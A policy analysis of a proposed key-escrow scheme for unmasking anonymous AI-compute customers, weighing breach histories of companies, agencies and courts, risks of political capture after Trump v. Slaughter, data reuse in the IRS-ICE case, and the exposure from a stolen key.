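Supporters of unmasking reply that without a key, the government could see a dangerous training run and be unable to stop it. Opponents answer that the agency can order the provider to suspend customer P-417 without learning who the customer is. The customer could even have a lawyer challenge the order in court under that code.

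Pausing a job until the customer comes forward is a good answer if the job is still running. A pause would cost a customer using 10,000 chips about $480,000 a day at $2 per chip-hour, so an innocent company would have a strong reason to come forward quickly. But the agency could also use that pressure to make customers unmask themselves on weak evidence, so it should need a judge's approval for any pause longer than a day or two.

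This answer is weaker if the customer can go elsewhere. By the end of April 10, P-417 has finished 41 of its 60 days of training. Customers save copies of a model during training in case the machines fail. If this customer has stored a recent copy outside the provider's data center, it can finish the model elsewhere with only another 19 days on similar chips, for about $9 million.

To prevent that, other American providers would have to recognize the customer when it arrived. The first provider could give them the customer's name, but then several of the customer's competitors would know it. Providers could instead share a code for each customer, like the one in the US stock-market database, and refuse anyone whose code was blocked. But as with that database, anyone able to run the secret calculation that produces the codes would hold an unmasking key.

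A suspension also comes too late if the tip arrives in June, after the job has ended. The provider could refuse to serve the customer again, but the agency would have no name to give investigators trying to trace the finished model.

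## Which custodians have been breached, and by whom

Opponents of an unmasking key predict that someone will eventually steal or misuse it. Companies, agencies and courts already keep secrets that thieves want just as much, so their history is the closest thing to a test of that prediction. Foreign intelligence services have broken into all three, and employees have sold or leaked records they already had access to.

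### Why a list of suspects is worth stealing

A thief can learn who rents chips from a cloud provider's customer list, but a spy service that steals a list of people under investigation learns which of its own operations the other side has discovered. It can then bring an agent home, destroy evidence, or leave the agent in place and feed investigators false information. Knowing which agents are not on the list is just as useful, because the service can keep using them.

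An unmasking scheme would create both kinds of list. The decrypted reports would be a customer list, and the custodian's log of requests would be a list of suspects. Suppose a foreign intelligence service rents chips through four front companies, and one of them is the customer behind P-417. That company knows it rented 10,000 chips from March 1, so it can recognize its own report. If the service sees a request about P-417 in the custodian's log and none about the other three companies' jobs, it knows to abandon that company and keep using the others. It can learn this without decrypting any names, so the custodian has to guard its log about as carefully as its key.

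### Wiretap lists at Google and the phone companies

Google's *A new approach to China* (2010) disclosed that the company had detected an attack from China in mid-December 2009. The attackers had stolen intellectual property and tried to get into the Gmail accounts of Chinese human rights activists. They apparently reached two accounts, where they could see subject lines and details such as the account's creation date. The statement did not mention surveillance orders.

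More than three years later, current and former US officials told the Washington Post that the attackers had also reached a database with years of information about American surveillance targets, including court orders. The Japan Times (2013), which carried the story, said it was unclear how much the attackers had learned. *Google Aurora Hack Was Chinese Counterespionage Operation* (Schwartz, 2013) reports a former official's warning that the attack might have been a ruse to mislead American intelligence.

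Schwartz also quotes David Aucsmith of Microsoft, who said that attackers, apparently the same ones, had tried and failed to find wiretap orders at his company. Aucsmith said a spy service can find out whether its agents have been discovered by breaking into the FBI, which is presumably difficult, or it can "break into the people that the courts have served paper on". A cloud provider that answered unmasking requests would be in that position. If an independent custodian answered them, the custodian would see the requests instead of the provider.

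Telephone companies receive far more such orders than Google does. Since 1994, US law has required them to build networks that allow lawful wiretaps. Salt Typhoon, a hacking group that American officials link to China's Ministry of State Security, got into the networks of at least nine large US telephone and internet companies. According to *Emerging details of Chinese hack leave US officials increasingly concerned*, a November 2024 New York Times report published in West Hawaii Today, officials thought the group had taken a nearly complete list of the phone numbers the Justice Department was monitoring. They did not believe the hackers had listened to those calls, but said the list almost certainly showed China which of its spies the United States had identified and which it had missed. The FBI told its field offices to check whether the hack had exposed informants.

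The government has publicly confirmed less than this. In November 2024 the FBI and CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, said the hackers had copied "certain information that was subject to U.S. law enforcement requests". Two months later, the Congressional Research Service's *Salt Typhoon Hacks of Telecommunications Companies and Federal Response Implications* (2025) noted that the hackers' methods and the specific systems they targeted were not public. The claim of a nearly complete list therefore rests on anonymous officials.

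The hackers stayed inside the biggest companies for more than a year. Defense One (2025) reports that some of the flaws they used dated from 2018 and that many companies had never installed the available fixes. Investigators also found systems without multifactor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password. The companies might never have noticed the intruders if Microsoft's researchers had not seen suspicious traffic and told them.

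T-Mobile did better against the same group. Its security team spent months looking for suspicious activity and found the hackers early. SC Media's *T-Mobile cybersecurity staff cut cable to expel Chinese hackers* (2026) reports that the company's security chief and three colleagues went to a data center in Bellevue, Washington, and cut the compromised system's cable. One contrast proves little, but it suggests that the quality of an organization's security can matter more than the type of organization.

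The government had some warning about the phone networks. *US Was Warned of Telecoms Risk Years Before Salt Typhoon Hack* (Gallagher, 2026) describes a June 2022 report to CISA that found "major structural vulnerabilities" in them. CISA kept the report from the public for four years. Senator Ron Wyden says that publishing it earlier would have given Congress time to impose security standards and prevent the Salt Typhoon hacks. That may be optimistic, because two former officials told Gallagher that the hackers did not get in through an old signaling protocol, one of the weaknesses in the report. One of the officials did say that the hackers had used the protocol for early scouting.

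In 2026 intruders also breached the FBI, which Aucsmith had presumed would be a difficult target. On February 17 the bureau began investigating unusual log entries on a system that stores pen register data, which are records of whom a monitored phone communicates with. The system also held personal information about the subjects of FBI investigations, according to a notice to Congress quoted by Newsday. Insurance Journal's *FBI Calls Breach of Sensitive Agency Networks a ‘Major Incident’* (2026) reports that the intruders exploited a commercial internet provider's infrastructure.

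*Suspected Chinese breach of FBI system exposed surveillance targets’ phone numbers* (Nextgov/FCW, 2026) cites people familiar with the breach, who said it had probably revealed the phone numbers of people the FBI was monitoring. The Wall Street Journal reported a suspected link to China, which Nextgov/FCW could not confirm. The published accounts include when the FBI noticed the intrusion but not when it began.

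### The Commerce Secretary's email

The Commerce Department would probably run a scheme for unmasking cloud compute customers, and hackers have already read a Commerce Secretary's email. The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024), by a panel of officials and outside experts, describes in unusual detail how they did it.

When someone logs in to Microsoft's email service, the company's identity system issues a token with a digital signature, and the mail server accepts the token if the signature is valid. Storm-0558, Microsoft's name for a group tied to China, obtained one of the signing keys and used it to forge tokens. Microsoft created the key in 2016 and meant to retire it in March 2021, but put this off. The key should have worked only for consumer accounts, but because of a second flaw it also worked for business and government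 accounts, so the group could read essentially any mailbox on the service.

Storm-0558 used this access to get into the mailboxes of more than 500 people at 22 organizations, including Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo and the US ambassador to China. It had access to some of the mailboxes for at least six weeks and downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

The State Department discovered the theft on June 15, 2023. It had paid extra for a log of mailbox access, and its security staff had written their own alert for unusual entries. Customers on cheaper plans did not have the log. Microsoft then investigated 46 possible explanations for how the group got the key, including that an insider copied it when it was created. At the time of the review, Microsoft still did not know how or when the group got it. The board found that other large cloud companies had security controls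 that Microsoft lacked, and called the intrusion preventable.

The Storm-0558 breach weakens the case that a large cloud provider is the safest place for a key. Microsoft had far more money and security staff than any independent custodian would have, yet the hackers stole a key from it, and Microsoft could not explain how. The State Department could catch them only because they had to log in to Microsoft's servers. A thief who had an unmasking key and copies of the reports would not need to log in.

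The stolen emails also point to a leak that no custodian can prevent. After an unmasking, the investigator will probably email the enforcement office about the company behind P-417. A spy who reads that email learns the company's name and that it is under suspicion, without needing the key.

According to the review, security researchers also link Storm-0558 to the 2009 attack on Google and a 2011 theft from the security company RSA. RSA made SecurID tokens, small devices that display a changing code that employees type when they log in. The attackers stole secret keys used to generate those codes. Tens of millions of people used the tokens, so RSA is the closest case here to a commercial escrow firm that holds keys for others.

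### A key at a Treasury supplier

On December 8, 2024, the software company BeyondTrust told the Treasury that an attacker had obtained one of its keys. The key helped secure a BeyondTrust service that let support staff connect remotely to Treasury computers. In a letter to Congress, the Treasury Department (2024) said the attacker had used the key to get past the service's security, reach some employees' workstations and open unclassified documents. The department attributed the attack to a Chinese state-sponsored group.

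BeyondTrust had first noticed something odd on December 2, according to The Stack, so six days passed before the Treasury knew. The Associated Press' *Treasury says Chinese hackers remotely accessed documents in 'major' cyber incident* (2024) notes that the department did not say how many workstations the attacker had reached or what kind of documents were on them. The Washington Post later reported that the hackers had got into the office that administers sanctions. Its files could give China another list of suspects, namely the companies the United States was planning to penalize.

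The Treasury also runs FinCEN's database of company owners. The Treasury's letter gives no indication that the hackers reached that database, so the breach is not evidence against it in particular, but it does show how a supplier can undermine a department's controls. FinCEN's rules on who may search for a name would do little to stop an intruder who had taken over an authorized user's computer.

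### The courts' filing system

If an agency needs a court order to unmask P-417, it has to tell the court why it is suspicious, so the court's files become another list of suspects. Federal courts keep their documents, including many sealed ones, in an electronic filing system. Risky Business, a cybersecurity publication, says hackers from Russia's foreign intelligence service compromised that system, and links this to Russia's long interest in American counterintelligence. The courts disclosed the breach in January 2021 and told judges to accept the most sensitive documents on paper or on a secure device.

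In August 2025 Politico reported another break-in, which officials feared might have exposed confidential informants. The courts' Administrative Office confirmed recent attacks on the system but did not name a culprit or say what the hackers had taken. The New York Times reported that investigators had found evidence of Russian involvement, and that the intruders had looked for criminal cases, some involving people with Russian or Eastern European surnames. According to Politico, the intruders used weaknesses that the courts had known about since the 2020 intrusion and had not fixed.

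This record is a good reason to keep unmasking applications out of the ordinary filing system, and a court that heard only a few dozen a year could take them all on paper. The record is much weaker evidence about whether a court could protect a share of a key on an offline device.

### Employees who sold or leaked names

The insider breach most like an improper unmasking happened at Twitter. Saudi officials recruited two employees, Ahmad Abouammo and Ali Alzabarah, to find out who was behind accounts that criticized the kingdom. According to a 2019 federal criminal complaint, Alzabarah looked up data on more than 6,000 accounts between May and November 2015. He could see email addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses, which can help identify the person behind a pseudonym. Abouammo received a luxury watch and at least $300,000.

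Twitter's access controls let Alzabarah, an engineer who kept the site running, view users' private information, although the complaint says that neither his job nor Abouammo's required it. Twitter's monitoring seems to have failed too, because the New York Times reported that the company learned of the plot from Western intelligence officials. Managers confronted Alzabarah in early December 2015, and he flew to Saudi Arabia the next day. A jury convicted Abouammo in 2022 of acting as an unregistered Saudi agent, and a judge sentenced him to three and a half years in prison.

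Coinbase, an American cryptocurrency exchange, has to check its customers' identities by law, so its files resemble those a cloud provider would keep under a know-your-customer rule. In May 2025 it disclosed that criminals had bribed some of its overseas support staff to copy customer records. It told Maine's attorney general that the breach had begun in December 2024 and affected 69,461 people. The records included names, addresses, images of identity documents and account balances. The criminals wanted to pose as Coinbase and trick customers into handing over their money. They also demanded $20 million to keep quiet, but Coinbase refused. It estimated that the breach would cost it between $180 million and $400 million, or roughly $2,600 to $5,800 per affected customer.

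In the months before the extortion email arrived on May 11, Coinbase had caught support staff opening records without a business reason and fired them. It did not realize that these incidents belonged to one campaign until it received the email. Support staff needed to see some customer data to do their jobs, so the failure was mainly in how much each of them could see and how easily outsiders could bribe them. Customers suing TaskUs, an outsourcing company that worked for Coinbase, allege that one of its employees photographed records with a phone for $200 a picture, which blocking downloads would not prevent.

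Charles Littlejohn, who worked for a contractor to the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), stole tax records for political reasons. Prosecutors said he had sought the job to get Donald Trump's tax returns. He took Trump's tax information in late 2018 and gave it to the New York Times, which published its findings in September 2020. In 2020 he also took records of thousands of the wealthiest Americans and gave them to ProPublica, a nonprofit news organization. The IRS later notified more than 405,000 taxpayers, most of them businesses, that the theft had affected them. In January 2024 a judge sentenced Littlejohn to five years in prison.

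Vetting failed because background checks cover debts, crimes and foreign contacts, none of which would have revealed Littlejohn's intentions. He got around the logs by searching the tax database with broad terms that did not name his target, and evaded the controls on large downloads by moving files to a private website and then to his own devices, including an iPod.

In all three cases, an employee or contractor could open a record without anyone else's approval. A custodian whose hardware requires a judge's signature to release each name would have prevented most of this access. It would not protect the provider's billing files, so a customer who mainly fears a bribed employee needs tighter access rights at the provider at least as much as a good custodian.

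### Nine cases by custodian

| Custodian | Attacker | Method | What the attacker got | Time before discovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google (2009) | Hackers from China | Malicious software | Reportedly, surveillance orders | Not public |
| US phone and internet companies (2024) | Salt Typhoon, tied to China | Old flaws and weak login checks | Reportedly, most wiretapped numbers | More than a year |
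| Microsoft (2023) | Storm-0558, tied to China | Stolen signing key | Email of over 500 people | About a month |
| Twitter (2015) | Saudi Arabia | Recruited employees | Contact details behind accounts | About six months |
| Coinbase (2024–25) | Criminals | Bribed support staff | Identity records of 69,461 people | More than four months |
| Treasury (2024) | Hackers backed by China | Key stolen from a supplier | Unclassified documents | At least six days |
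| FBI (2026) | China suspected | An internet provider's infrastructure | Probably, targets' phone numbers | Not public |
| IRS (2018–20) | A contractor's employee | Broad searches, personal devices | Tax records | Nearly two years |
| Federal courts (2025) | Russia suspected | Reportedly, flaws known since 2020 | Possibly sealed files | Not public |

In four of these cases, the attacker got in through an outside company or its staff: BeyondTrust at the Treasury, an internet provider at the FBI, outsourced support at Coinbase and a consulting firm at the IRS. A custodian with ten employees would have to hire outsiders for most of its technical work, so it would be more exposed to such attacks than a department that can do some of its own.

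Custodians often learned of a breach from someone else. The State Department told Microsoft, Microsoft told the phone companies, BeyondTrust told the Treasury, intelligence officials told Twitter, and the IRS could have learned from the newspaper that Trump's tax information had leaked. A custodian that reports no breaches may therefore have had one that nobody has told it about.

### Why the record gives no failure rates

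The table has five rows for companies and four for public bodies. It covers the best-documented cases, which are a poor sample, so the counts don't show that companies are worse custodians. Adding the forged police requests, the i-PIN fraud and the Ronin and Bybit thefts would not make the sample more representative.

Nobody has counted the comparable bodies that have never had a breach, either. If four public bodies lost names, that would be 10% of the total if 40 held similar records, but only 0.1% if 4,000 did. It is not obvious which bodies to count. A county tax office, for example, holds confidential records, but Chinese intelligence probably has little interest in them.

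Disclosure rules also differ. Federal agencies must tell Congress about a "major incident", though the Justice Department asked the recipients of its notice about the FBI breach to keep it confidential. Publicly traded companies must disclose breaches that matter to investors. State laws require companies to notify people whose personal data has leaked, which is how the number of affected Coinbase customers became public. A law firm or nonprofit that lost the names of corporate compute customers might not have to tell the public under any of these rules.

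Uneven disclosure can make the safer type of custodian look riskier. Suppose that 10 of 100 agencies and 20 of 100 law firms suffer a breach (the numbers are invented). If the public hears about 80% of the agencies' breaches and 20% of the law firms', it will know of eight breached agencies and four breached law firms. Agencies will then appear twice as likely to be breached as law firms, although they are actually half as likely.

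Even public accounts of a breach can stay incomplete for years, as Google's did. Thorough official reviews are rare and may become rarer. The Cyber Safety Review Board was investigating Salt Typhoon when the Trump administration removed its members in January 2025 (Nextgov/FCW, *FBI asks public for tips about Salt Typhoon telecom hacks*, 2025).

An independent custodian of compute customers' names has no track record, and a clean record elsewhere is weak evidence of security unless the body held something that spies wanted. The cases do show that capable attackers go after lists of suspects wherever they are kept, and that companies, agencies and courts have all failed to keep such attackers out.

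### Small custodians and cheaper flaw-finding

Most of these breaches also date from a time when finding a new software flaw took skilled people. In 2012 the security company Symantec reported that the group behind the attack on Google seemed to have an unlimited supply of flaws unknown to software makers, according to Schwartz. Few other attackers could match that. By 2026 AI models were finding large numbers of flaws, and software makers were struggling to fix them as quickly.

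A small custodian can no longer assume that only an intelligence service would find a way into its systems, and it has many more updates to install. Phone companies with thousands of technical staff left fixes from 2018 uninstalled, so a body with ten employees could easily fall behind.

The custodian can use the same AI tools to check its own software. This should work best for the program on its offline device, which does little more than verify an order and decrypt a short text. An AI model and a few engineers could examine every line of it. The office computers are harder to protect because they run large programs written by other companies. If the custodian's staff kept the log of requests on those computers, a thief could learn that the agency suspected P-417 without obtaining the key.

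## Which custodians can be captured or turned to new purposes

A government that chooses the custodian or interprets its rules can use the key through the normal procedure instead of stealing it. Every name it unmasks will have an authorization in the log. An industry that wins over the custodian has a similar advantage.

Industry influence often works through people's careers. Suppose the head of an independent custodian hopes to work for a large cloud provider, and a judge orders the unmasking of P-417, a customer of that provider. The custodian returns the order because of a formatting error, then returns it again a week later because of another. P-417's compute job ends on April 29, before anyone has read the name. An auditor who checks every unmasking will miss the delay because P-417 was never unmasked.

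Political control can be more direct. Suppose a minister's favored company is about to launch a model, and the minister wants to help by finding out whether a rival is close behind. The minister cites national security and asks the custodian to identify P-417. The custodian's head refuses, so the government appoints a replacement, who agrees.

Officials can also use the names for a purpose other than the one they were collected for, without bribing or dismissing anybody. A tax office might ask for every compute customer's name to check how they reported their spending. Trade negotiators might want to know which foreign companies depend on American chips. These aims may be respectable, but customers would have accepted the scheme on the understanding that only a suspected violation of export controls could expose them.

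### The president's power to dismiss

In March 2025 President Trump dismissed Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, the two remaining Democrats on the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer protection law. Commissioners had seven-year terms, and the statute allowed the president to remove them only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". He alleged none of these, and told them that keeping them was inconsistent with his administration's priorities.

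On June 29, 2026, the Supreme Court ruled six to three in *Trump v. Slaughter* that this protection is unconstitutional. Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that the Constitution gives executive power to one president, who can answer for subordinates only if he can dismiss them. The Court overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 decision that had let Congress protect FTC commissioners. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) concludes that the president can probably now dismiss members of dozens of similar agencies at will.

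The ruling leaves Congress some room, because it covers only officials who exercise executive power, and the Court declined to define the limits of that power. The Court did say that an agency exercises executive power when it carries out a congressional mandate against private parties. A custodian that weighs the agency's suspicions and decides whether to unmask P-417 would probably be doing that. One that only verifies a judge's signature and decrypts has a better argument that the ruling doesn't cover it, since it makes no rules, hears no cases and sues nobody. But that argument is untested, so Congress should not rely on it alone.

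Federal judges are the safest choice. The Constitution gives them life tenure, and Chief Justice Roberts cited their courts as an example of offices without executive power, according to Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026).

The president also cannot dismiss the head of GAO, which works for Congress. Democracy Docket's *Shattering decades of precedent, Supreme Court expands Trump's dismissal powers* quotes the majority accepting that Congress may create independent agencies "to assist it with its functions". Auditing unmaskings should count as one of those functions. Giving GAO a share of the key is riskier, because the Court held in *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986) that Congress cannot assign executive duties to the head of GAO, since Congress can remove that official. A customer fighting an unmasking could argue that decrypting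 names for investigators is an executive duty.

Congress could instead let a court appoint the custodian's head. The Constitution allows this for "inferior officers", who work under another official's supervision, and by long tradition whoever appoints such an officer can also remove them. The Congressional Research Service warns that *Slaughter* may have called this tradition into question and may also affect the job protections of ordinary civil servants. A custodian's engineers could therefore be as exposed to pressure as its head.

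Setting up the custodian as a nonprofit does not help if the government appoints its board. In 2010 the Supreme Court struck down limits on removing members of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which Congress had created as a nonprofit corporation. The president cannot dismiss the partners of a private law firm or the staff of a digital rights group, but a statute would still have to prevent the agency from ending such an organization's role as custodian whenever the organization refused a request.

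The Court did make an exception for the Federal Reserve on the same day, in *Trump v. Cook*. The Congressional Research Service says the Court upheld the job protection of Federal Reserve governors because of the bank's "distinct historical tradition". *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director* (Bomboy, 2026) describes a narrower ruling, that the administration had not let the governor argue her case. On either reading, a new compute custodian would have no comparable history to rely on.

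### An oversight board without a quorum

The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, which examines whether American counterterrorism programs respect privacy, does a job much like the one an outside auditor of unmaskings would do. It has five seats, with members from both parties serving six-year terms.

In January 2025 the president dismissed the Democratic members of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board. One of them, the chair, had already planned to leave. Two others, Travis LeBlanc and Edward Felten, sued. The Record reports that the board was left with one member, a Republican, and could not open or close projects with so few, although its staff could continue work the board had already approved.

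In May 2025, a district judge declared the dismissals of LeBlanc and Felten "null and void" in *LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board*. The statute does not expressly limit dismissals, but the judge found that at-will removal conflicts with the design of a nonpartisan expert board, according to Nextgov's *Judge overturns firing of Democrats on intelligence and privacy oversight body* (2025). In July, the D.C. Circuit (2025), the federal appeals court in Washington, suspended that ruling. In October, it put the appeal on hold until the Supreme Court decided *Slaughter*, as Bloomberg Law's *Appeal of Trump's Privacy-Board Firings Put on Hold by D.C. Cir* (2025) reported.

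*Slaughter* does not obviously decide LeBlanc and Felten's case, because the board mainly advises and reports, and has nothing like the FTC's power over companies. They could still lose on the simpler ground that the board's statute does not expressly limit dismissals. A compute statute should at least state such a limit for its auditor.

The Congressional Research Service notes that Congress can still require a quorum, a minimum number of members who must be present before an agency acts. This would be useful for an unmasking custodian. Suppose its board has five seats and a quorum of three, and the president dismisses three members for refusing to unmask P-417. The remaining two cannot approve anything until the Senate confirms a replacement, so the minister who wanted the name has to wait, as does anyone with a justified request.

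For an auditor, a quorum has the opposite effect, because the president could stop new inquiries by dismissing three members and not replacing them. An auditor should therefore be able to open a file even when only one member is left.

Congress could also require a supermajority, such as four votes out of five. If the president's party may hold only three seats, unmasking a customer would require at least one vote from outside that party. The required share should be of all seats, not just of members present. Otherwise the president could dismiss the dissenters and win a unanimous vote from the remaining members.

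### Rules written elsewhere in the government

A president can direct an agency without dismissing anyone. The Bureau of Industry and Security announced its rule on remote access to chips in November 2026 and described it as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, the White House body that coordinates security policy. The Bureau issued the rule and its parent department will enforce it, but by the Bureau's own account, others decided its contents.

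This means that customers who read a statute naming the Secretary of Commerce to approve unmaskings could not assume that the Secretary would make the decision. Nothing about this is improper, since departments often work on rules together, a president may coordinate them, and remote access to chips is plainly a matter of national security. It is also not evidence that anyone has misused a customer's name.

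The Bureau acknowledged the direction in a press release, but an instruction to look into P-417 could be given in a phone call that nobody records. Congress could require officials who apply to unmask a customer to name, under oath, everyone outside the agency who asked for the unmasking. A minister who wanted a customer unmasked to help a favored company would then need an official willing to lie to a judge.

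### Tax records and immigration enforcement

Tax records are the best recent example of reuse. Congress made them confidential in 1976, after Watergate and what the D.C. Circuit described in *Centro de Trabajadores Unidos v. Bessent* (2026) as White House efforts to harass people on its "enemies list". One of several exceptions in the law, section 6103 of the tax code, lets federal officials obtain limited information for a criminal investigation unrelated to tax. They must ask in writing, supply the taxpayer's name and address, cite the law under which they are investigating and give specific reasons. Only officials "personally and directly engaged" in the case may receive the information.

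The IRS had long read this exception narrowly. It told its staff that "Requests for addresses only are invalid", and in 2017 it said it was not authorized to share tax data with Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE).

In March 2025 the president issued an executive order against "information silos" to make it easier for agencies to share data. On April 7 the government signed an agreement that let ICE ask the IRS for the addresses of people under criminal investigation for failing to leave the country. The acting IRS commissioner resigned over the agreement, according to the Associated Press article *Court says the IRS can continue to share immigrants' taxpayer data* (2026).

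ICE asked the IRS for about 1.28 million addresses in June 2025, and in August the IRS supplied 47,289, or 3.7%. *The IRS Provided Addresses for Nearly 47,000 Persons* (2026), a report by the Treasury's inspector general for tax, describes how the IRS decided which to release. A program checked only that ICE had filled in the address field and that the field contained a five- or nine-digit number, which might be a ZIP code. It accepted entries like "NO ADDRESS PROVIDED" followed by 99999. The IRS later estimated that ICE had given incomplete or insufficient addresses for fewer than 5% of the people whose addresses were released, or at most about 2,360.

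TIGTA also found that ICE had not resolved security findings from a 2023 review of how it protects tax information. *Updates on Litigation over the IRS-ICE Information-Sharing Agreement* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) reports that the government told a court that a single ICE employee received all the addresses.

Courts have so far left the agreement in place but blocked the way the agencies carried it out. In February 2026 the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the agreement, holding that the statute allows the IRS to disclose an address in response to a valid request, whatever the IRS had previously told its staff. On September 8 the same court upheld an order that forbids the IRS to share more records with ICE under this exception unless it complies strictly with the statute. The judges found that the agencies' procedure probably broke the law because it neither required ICE to supply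 an address nor limited disclosure to officials working on the case. They warned that officials face "steep civil and criminal consequences" for willful violations, as quoted in FedScoop's *Appeals court keeps block on IRS from sharing taxpayer data with ICE*.

A judge in Massachusetts had already barred ICE from using the addresses it had received. The First Circuit heard the government's appeal on October 7, 2026. Law360's *1st Circ. Skeptical Of Legal Basis For IRS-ICE Data Sharing* reports that the judges repeatedly suggested the government's reading of the exception could let it target nearly anyone's returns. All these rulings are preliminary, so no court has made a final decision on whether the disclosures were legal.

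The government reinterpreted an exception in section 6103 without any change to the statute by Congress, and a program then applied the new interpretation to more than a million people at once. A court eventually told ICE not to use the addresses, but ICE had already had them for about six months. The courts could intervene because news reports had prompted organizations to sue. A compute customer who never learns of an unmasking cannot sue, which is a further reason to notify customers afterwards.

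A compute statute can reduce the risk by listing the permitted purposes without a general phrase such as "and related laws". It should also bar officials from getting the same names from the provider's files for any other purpose revealed by the reports. Even then, a ban on reusing government records may not stop an agency from buying similar data. In June 2026 ICE agreed to a data subscription contract for taxpayer identification numbers, according to a Politico report quoted in TaxProf Blog's *The IRS Provided Addresses for Nearly 47,000 Persons to ICE* (2026).

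Encryption adds a barrier that the tax law lacked. The IRS could read its own records, so it could run 1.28 million searches without anyone else's help. If a compute agency held only encrypted names, and the custodian's device required a judge's order to decrypt each one, the agency would have to give a judge a reason for each customer instead of running one program over all 1,000 recoverable names.

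### Which defenses a majority could undo

A government that controls the legislature can repeal nearly any safeguard, so it matters whether the repeal has to happen openly. The table is for a custodian in the United States.

| Defense | What officials could do without a new law | What a legislative majority could do | How visible it would be |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed term for the custodian's head | Probably dismiss the head, if the work is executive | Abolish the post | A dismissal usually makes the news |
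| Separate funding | Delay any payments they control | Cut the levy in a large budget bill | Few people would notice |
| Ban on reuse | Reinterpret an exception | Add an exception | An amendment is public, but a reinterpretation may not be |
| Share-holders in different branches | Press executive-branch holders, if there are any | Order American holders to cooperate, or replace them | A new law would be hard to hide |
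| Share-holders abroad | Ask the foreign governments for help | Order providers to use a new key | Every provider would know |
| Published counts | Publish late or change the definitions | Repeal the duty to publish | A missing report is obvious, a new definition much less so |

Even where a fixed term no longer prevents a dismissal, it makes one easier to recognize. If the head's term runs until 2031 and the president removes them in 2028, a week after the head refused a request, reporters and members of Congress will ask why. Without a fixed term, the government can present the same change as routine.

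Funding is easier to attack quietly. Lawmakers could cut the levy from 0.1% to 0.02% in one line of a bill hundreds of pages long, reducing the custodian's annual income from $2.9 million to $580,000. A custodian with two or three employees might then accept the agency's offer to lend it staff. A reserve worth two years' spending would give the custodian time to object to the cut.

Keeping key shares abroad protects past reports better than future ones. With three of the five shares abroad, Congress could not force the holders to decrypt the name behind P-417. But it could order providers to encrypt all later names with a new public key and give the government the matching private key. Customers would at least find out before their next job and could rent elsewhere.

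The agency would find it harder to falsify its figures if the share-holders kept separate counts. If it reports 12 unmaskings and each uses exactly three partial results, the holders' logs should contain 36 entries. If the holders together report 45, the agency has left out three. This works only if the holders are allowed to publish their counts. Britain served its order to Apple in secret, and a similar gag on the holders would remove much of the protection attributed to visibility in the table.

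An independent custodian is also easier to lose than to restore. Justice Neil Gorsuch, who joined the majority in *Slaughter*, noted that a president would probably veto a bill reducing the power of the agencies he controls, so Congress might need two-thirds of both houses to pass it. A bill to restore a custodian's independence would face the same obstacle. Congress should therefore put the custodian beyond the president's control in the original statute, before anyone has a list of names to defend.

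In a parliamentary system such as Britain's, the government usually has a majority in the lower house, and courts cannot strike down an act of Parliament. A domestic division of powers is therefore less useful there than in the United States, which makes a share held abroad more useful.

### A custodian that answers to nobody

All these defenses could also make custodians hard to hold accountable. In *Slaughter*, the majority quotes Alexander Hamilton's warning that dividing executive power among several people "tends to conceal faults and destroy responsibility". The argument fits a divided key closely. If four of five share-holders decline to act on a valid order for P-417 and the customer turns out to be a sanctioned company, each can say that the other three would have blocked it anyway, and voters cannot punish any of them. Caruso (2026), in *Supreme Court rules for presidential removal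 power in Trump v. Slaughter*, makes the same complaint about the old FTC, describing its officials as having "no meaningful check on their power".

Independence from the president can also leave a custodian open to influence from others. The majority in *Slaughter* observes that independent agencies often become more subservient to Congress. A committee chair whose state depends on data centers could pressure the custodian without formally instructing it.

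The industry could also capture the custodian through its funding. If one provider runs 40 of the 100 jobs in a year, all the size of P-417, its jobs bring in $1.16 million of the custodian's $2.9 million. The provider cannot legally withhold the levy, but it can lobby to lower it. Competing escrow firms would be worse, because a provider that could choose its custodian might well pick the one slowest to answer the agency, and a firm that answered promptly would lose business. Some providers also compete with their customers, so they could use the choice to expose a rival as easily as to protect a client. The statute should assign the custodian and fix the levy rate for several years.

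Most of this danger comes from discretion, so it is much smaller with a custodian that only checks orders. Congress could give such a custodian 24 hours after receiving the order for P-417 to decrypt the name or send the judge a written objection. If it did neither, the judge could fine it or transfer its role to a substitute named in advance. The custodian would also have to publish how many orders it had delayed or returned, so that people would notice if its head, hoping for a job at a cloud provider, kept returning orders over formatting errors.

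## What a stolen key exposes and how to limit the damage

Judges and Congress can do little about a foreign thief who has copied the key, though a judge can forbid an agency to use names it obtained improperly, and Congress can replace a custodian that has come to serve someone else.

To unmask customers, a thief needs both the private key and the encrypted reports, but can get them years apart. Suppose hackers break into the agency's computers in June, after job P-417 has ended, and copy every report. They can see that somebody used 10,000 chips from March 1 to April 29, because the provider left those details unencrypted for the agency. They can't read the customer's name, so they store the reports. Two years later, one of the custodian's employees sells them the private key, and they decrypt every customer's name that day.

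When the custodian discovers the sale, it replaces the key, which protects customers whose jobs start afterwards. The agency can re-encrypt its old reports with the new public key, but the old private key still decrypts the hackers' copies. The NSA warned in December 2026 that adversaries already collect encrypted information to decrypt later, according to *NSA Urges Immediate Move to Post-Quantum Encryption After AI Cryptography Warnings* (Faisal, 2026).

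A thief needs both the reports and the key to unmask anyone, so the custodian can still prevent it if only one has been stolen. If hackers have copied only the reports, the custodian can switch the agency's reports to a new key and destroy the old one, which leaves the stolen copies unreadable for as long as the encryption holds. If they have only the key, the agency can switch its reports to a new key and delete the old versions, including backups. The custodian should switch keys this way after any suspected break-in, since it may not find out in time whether the thief has both.

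### What the names add

A thief who has the customers' names knows who rented how many chips, when, and from which provider. The thief can often guess what a customer was training from its next product launch.

The thief can also sort the reports by customer, which the separate code for each job is meant to prevent. Five years of reports might show a company doubling its computing every year, then skipping a year, then moving to another provider. Its rivals could learn more from that history than from any single job. A thief who also has the custodian's log of requests can see which customers the agency suspects.

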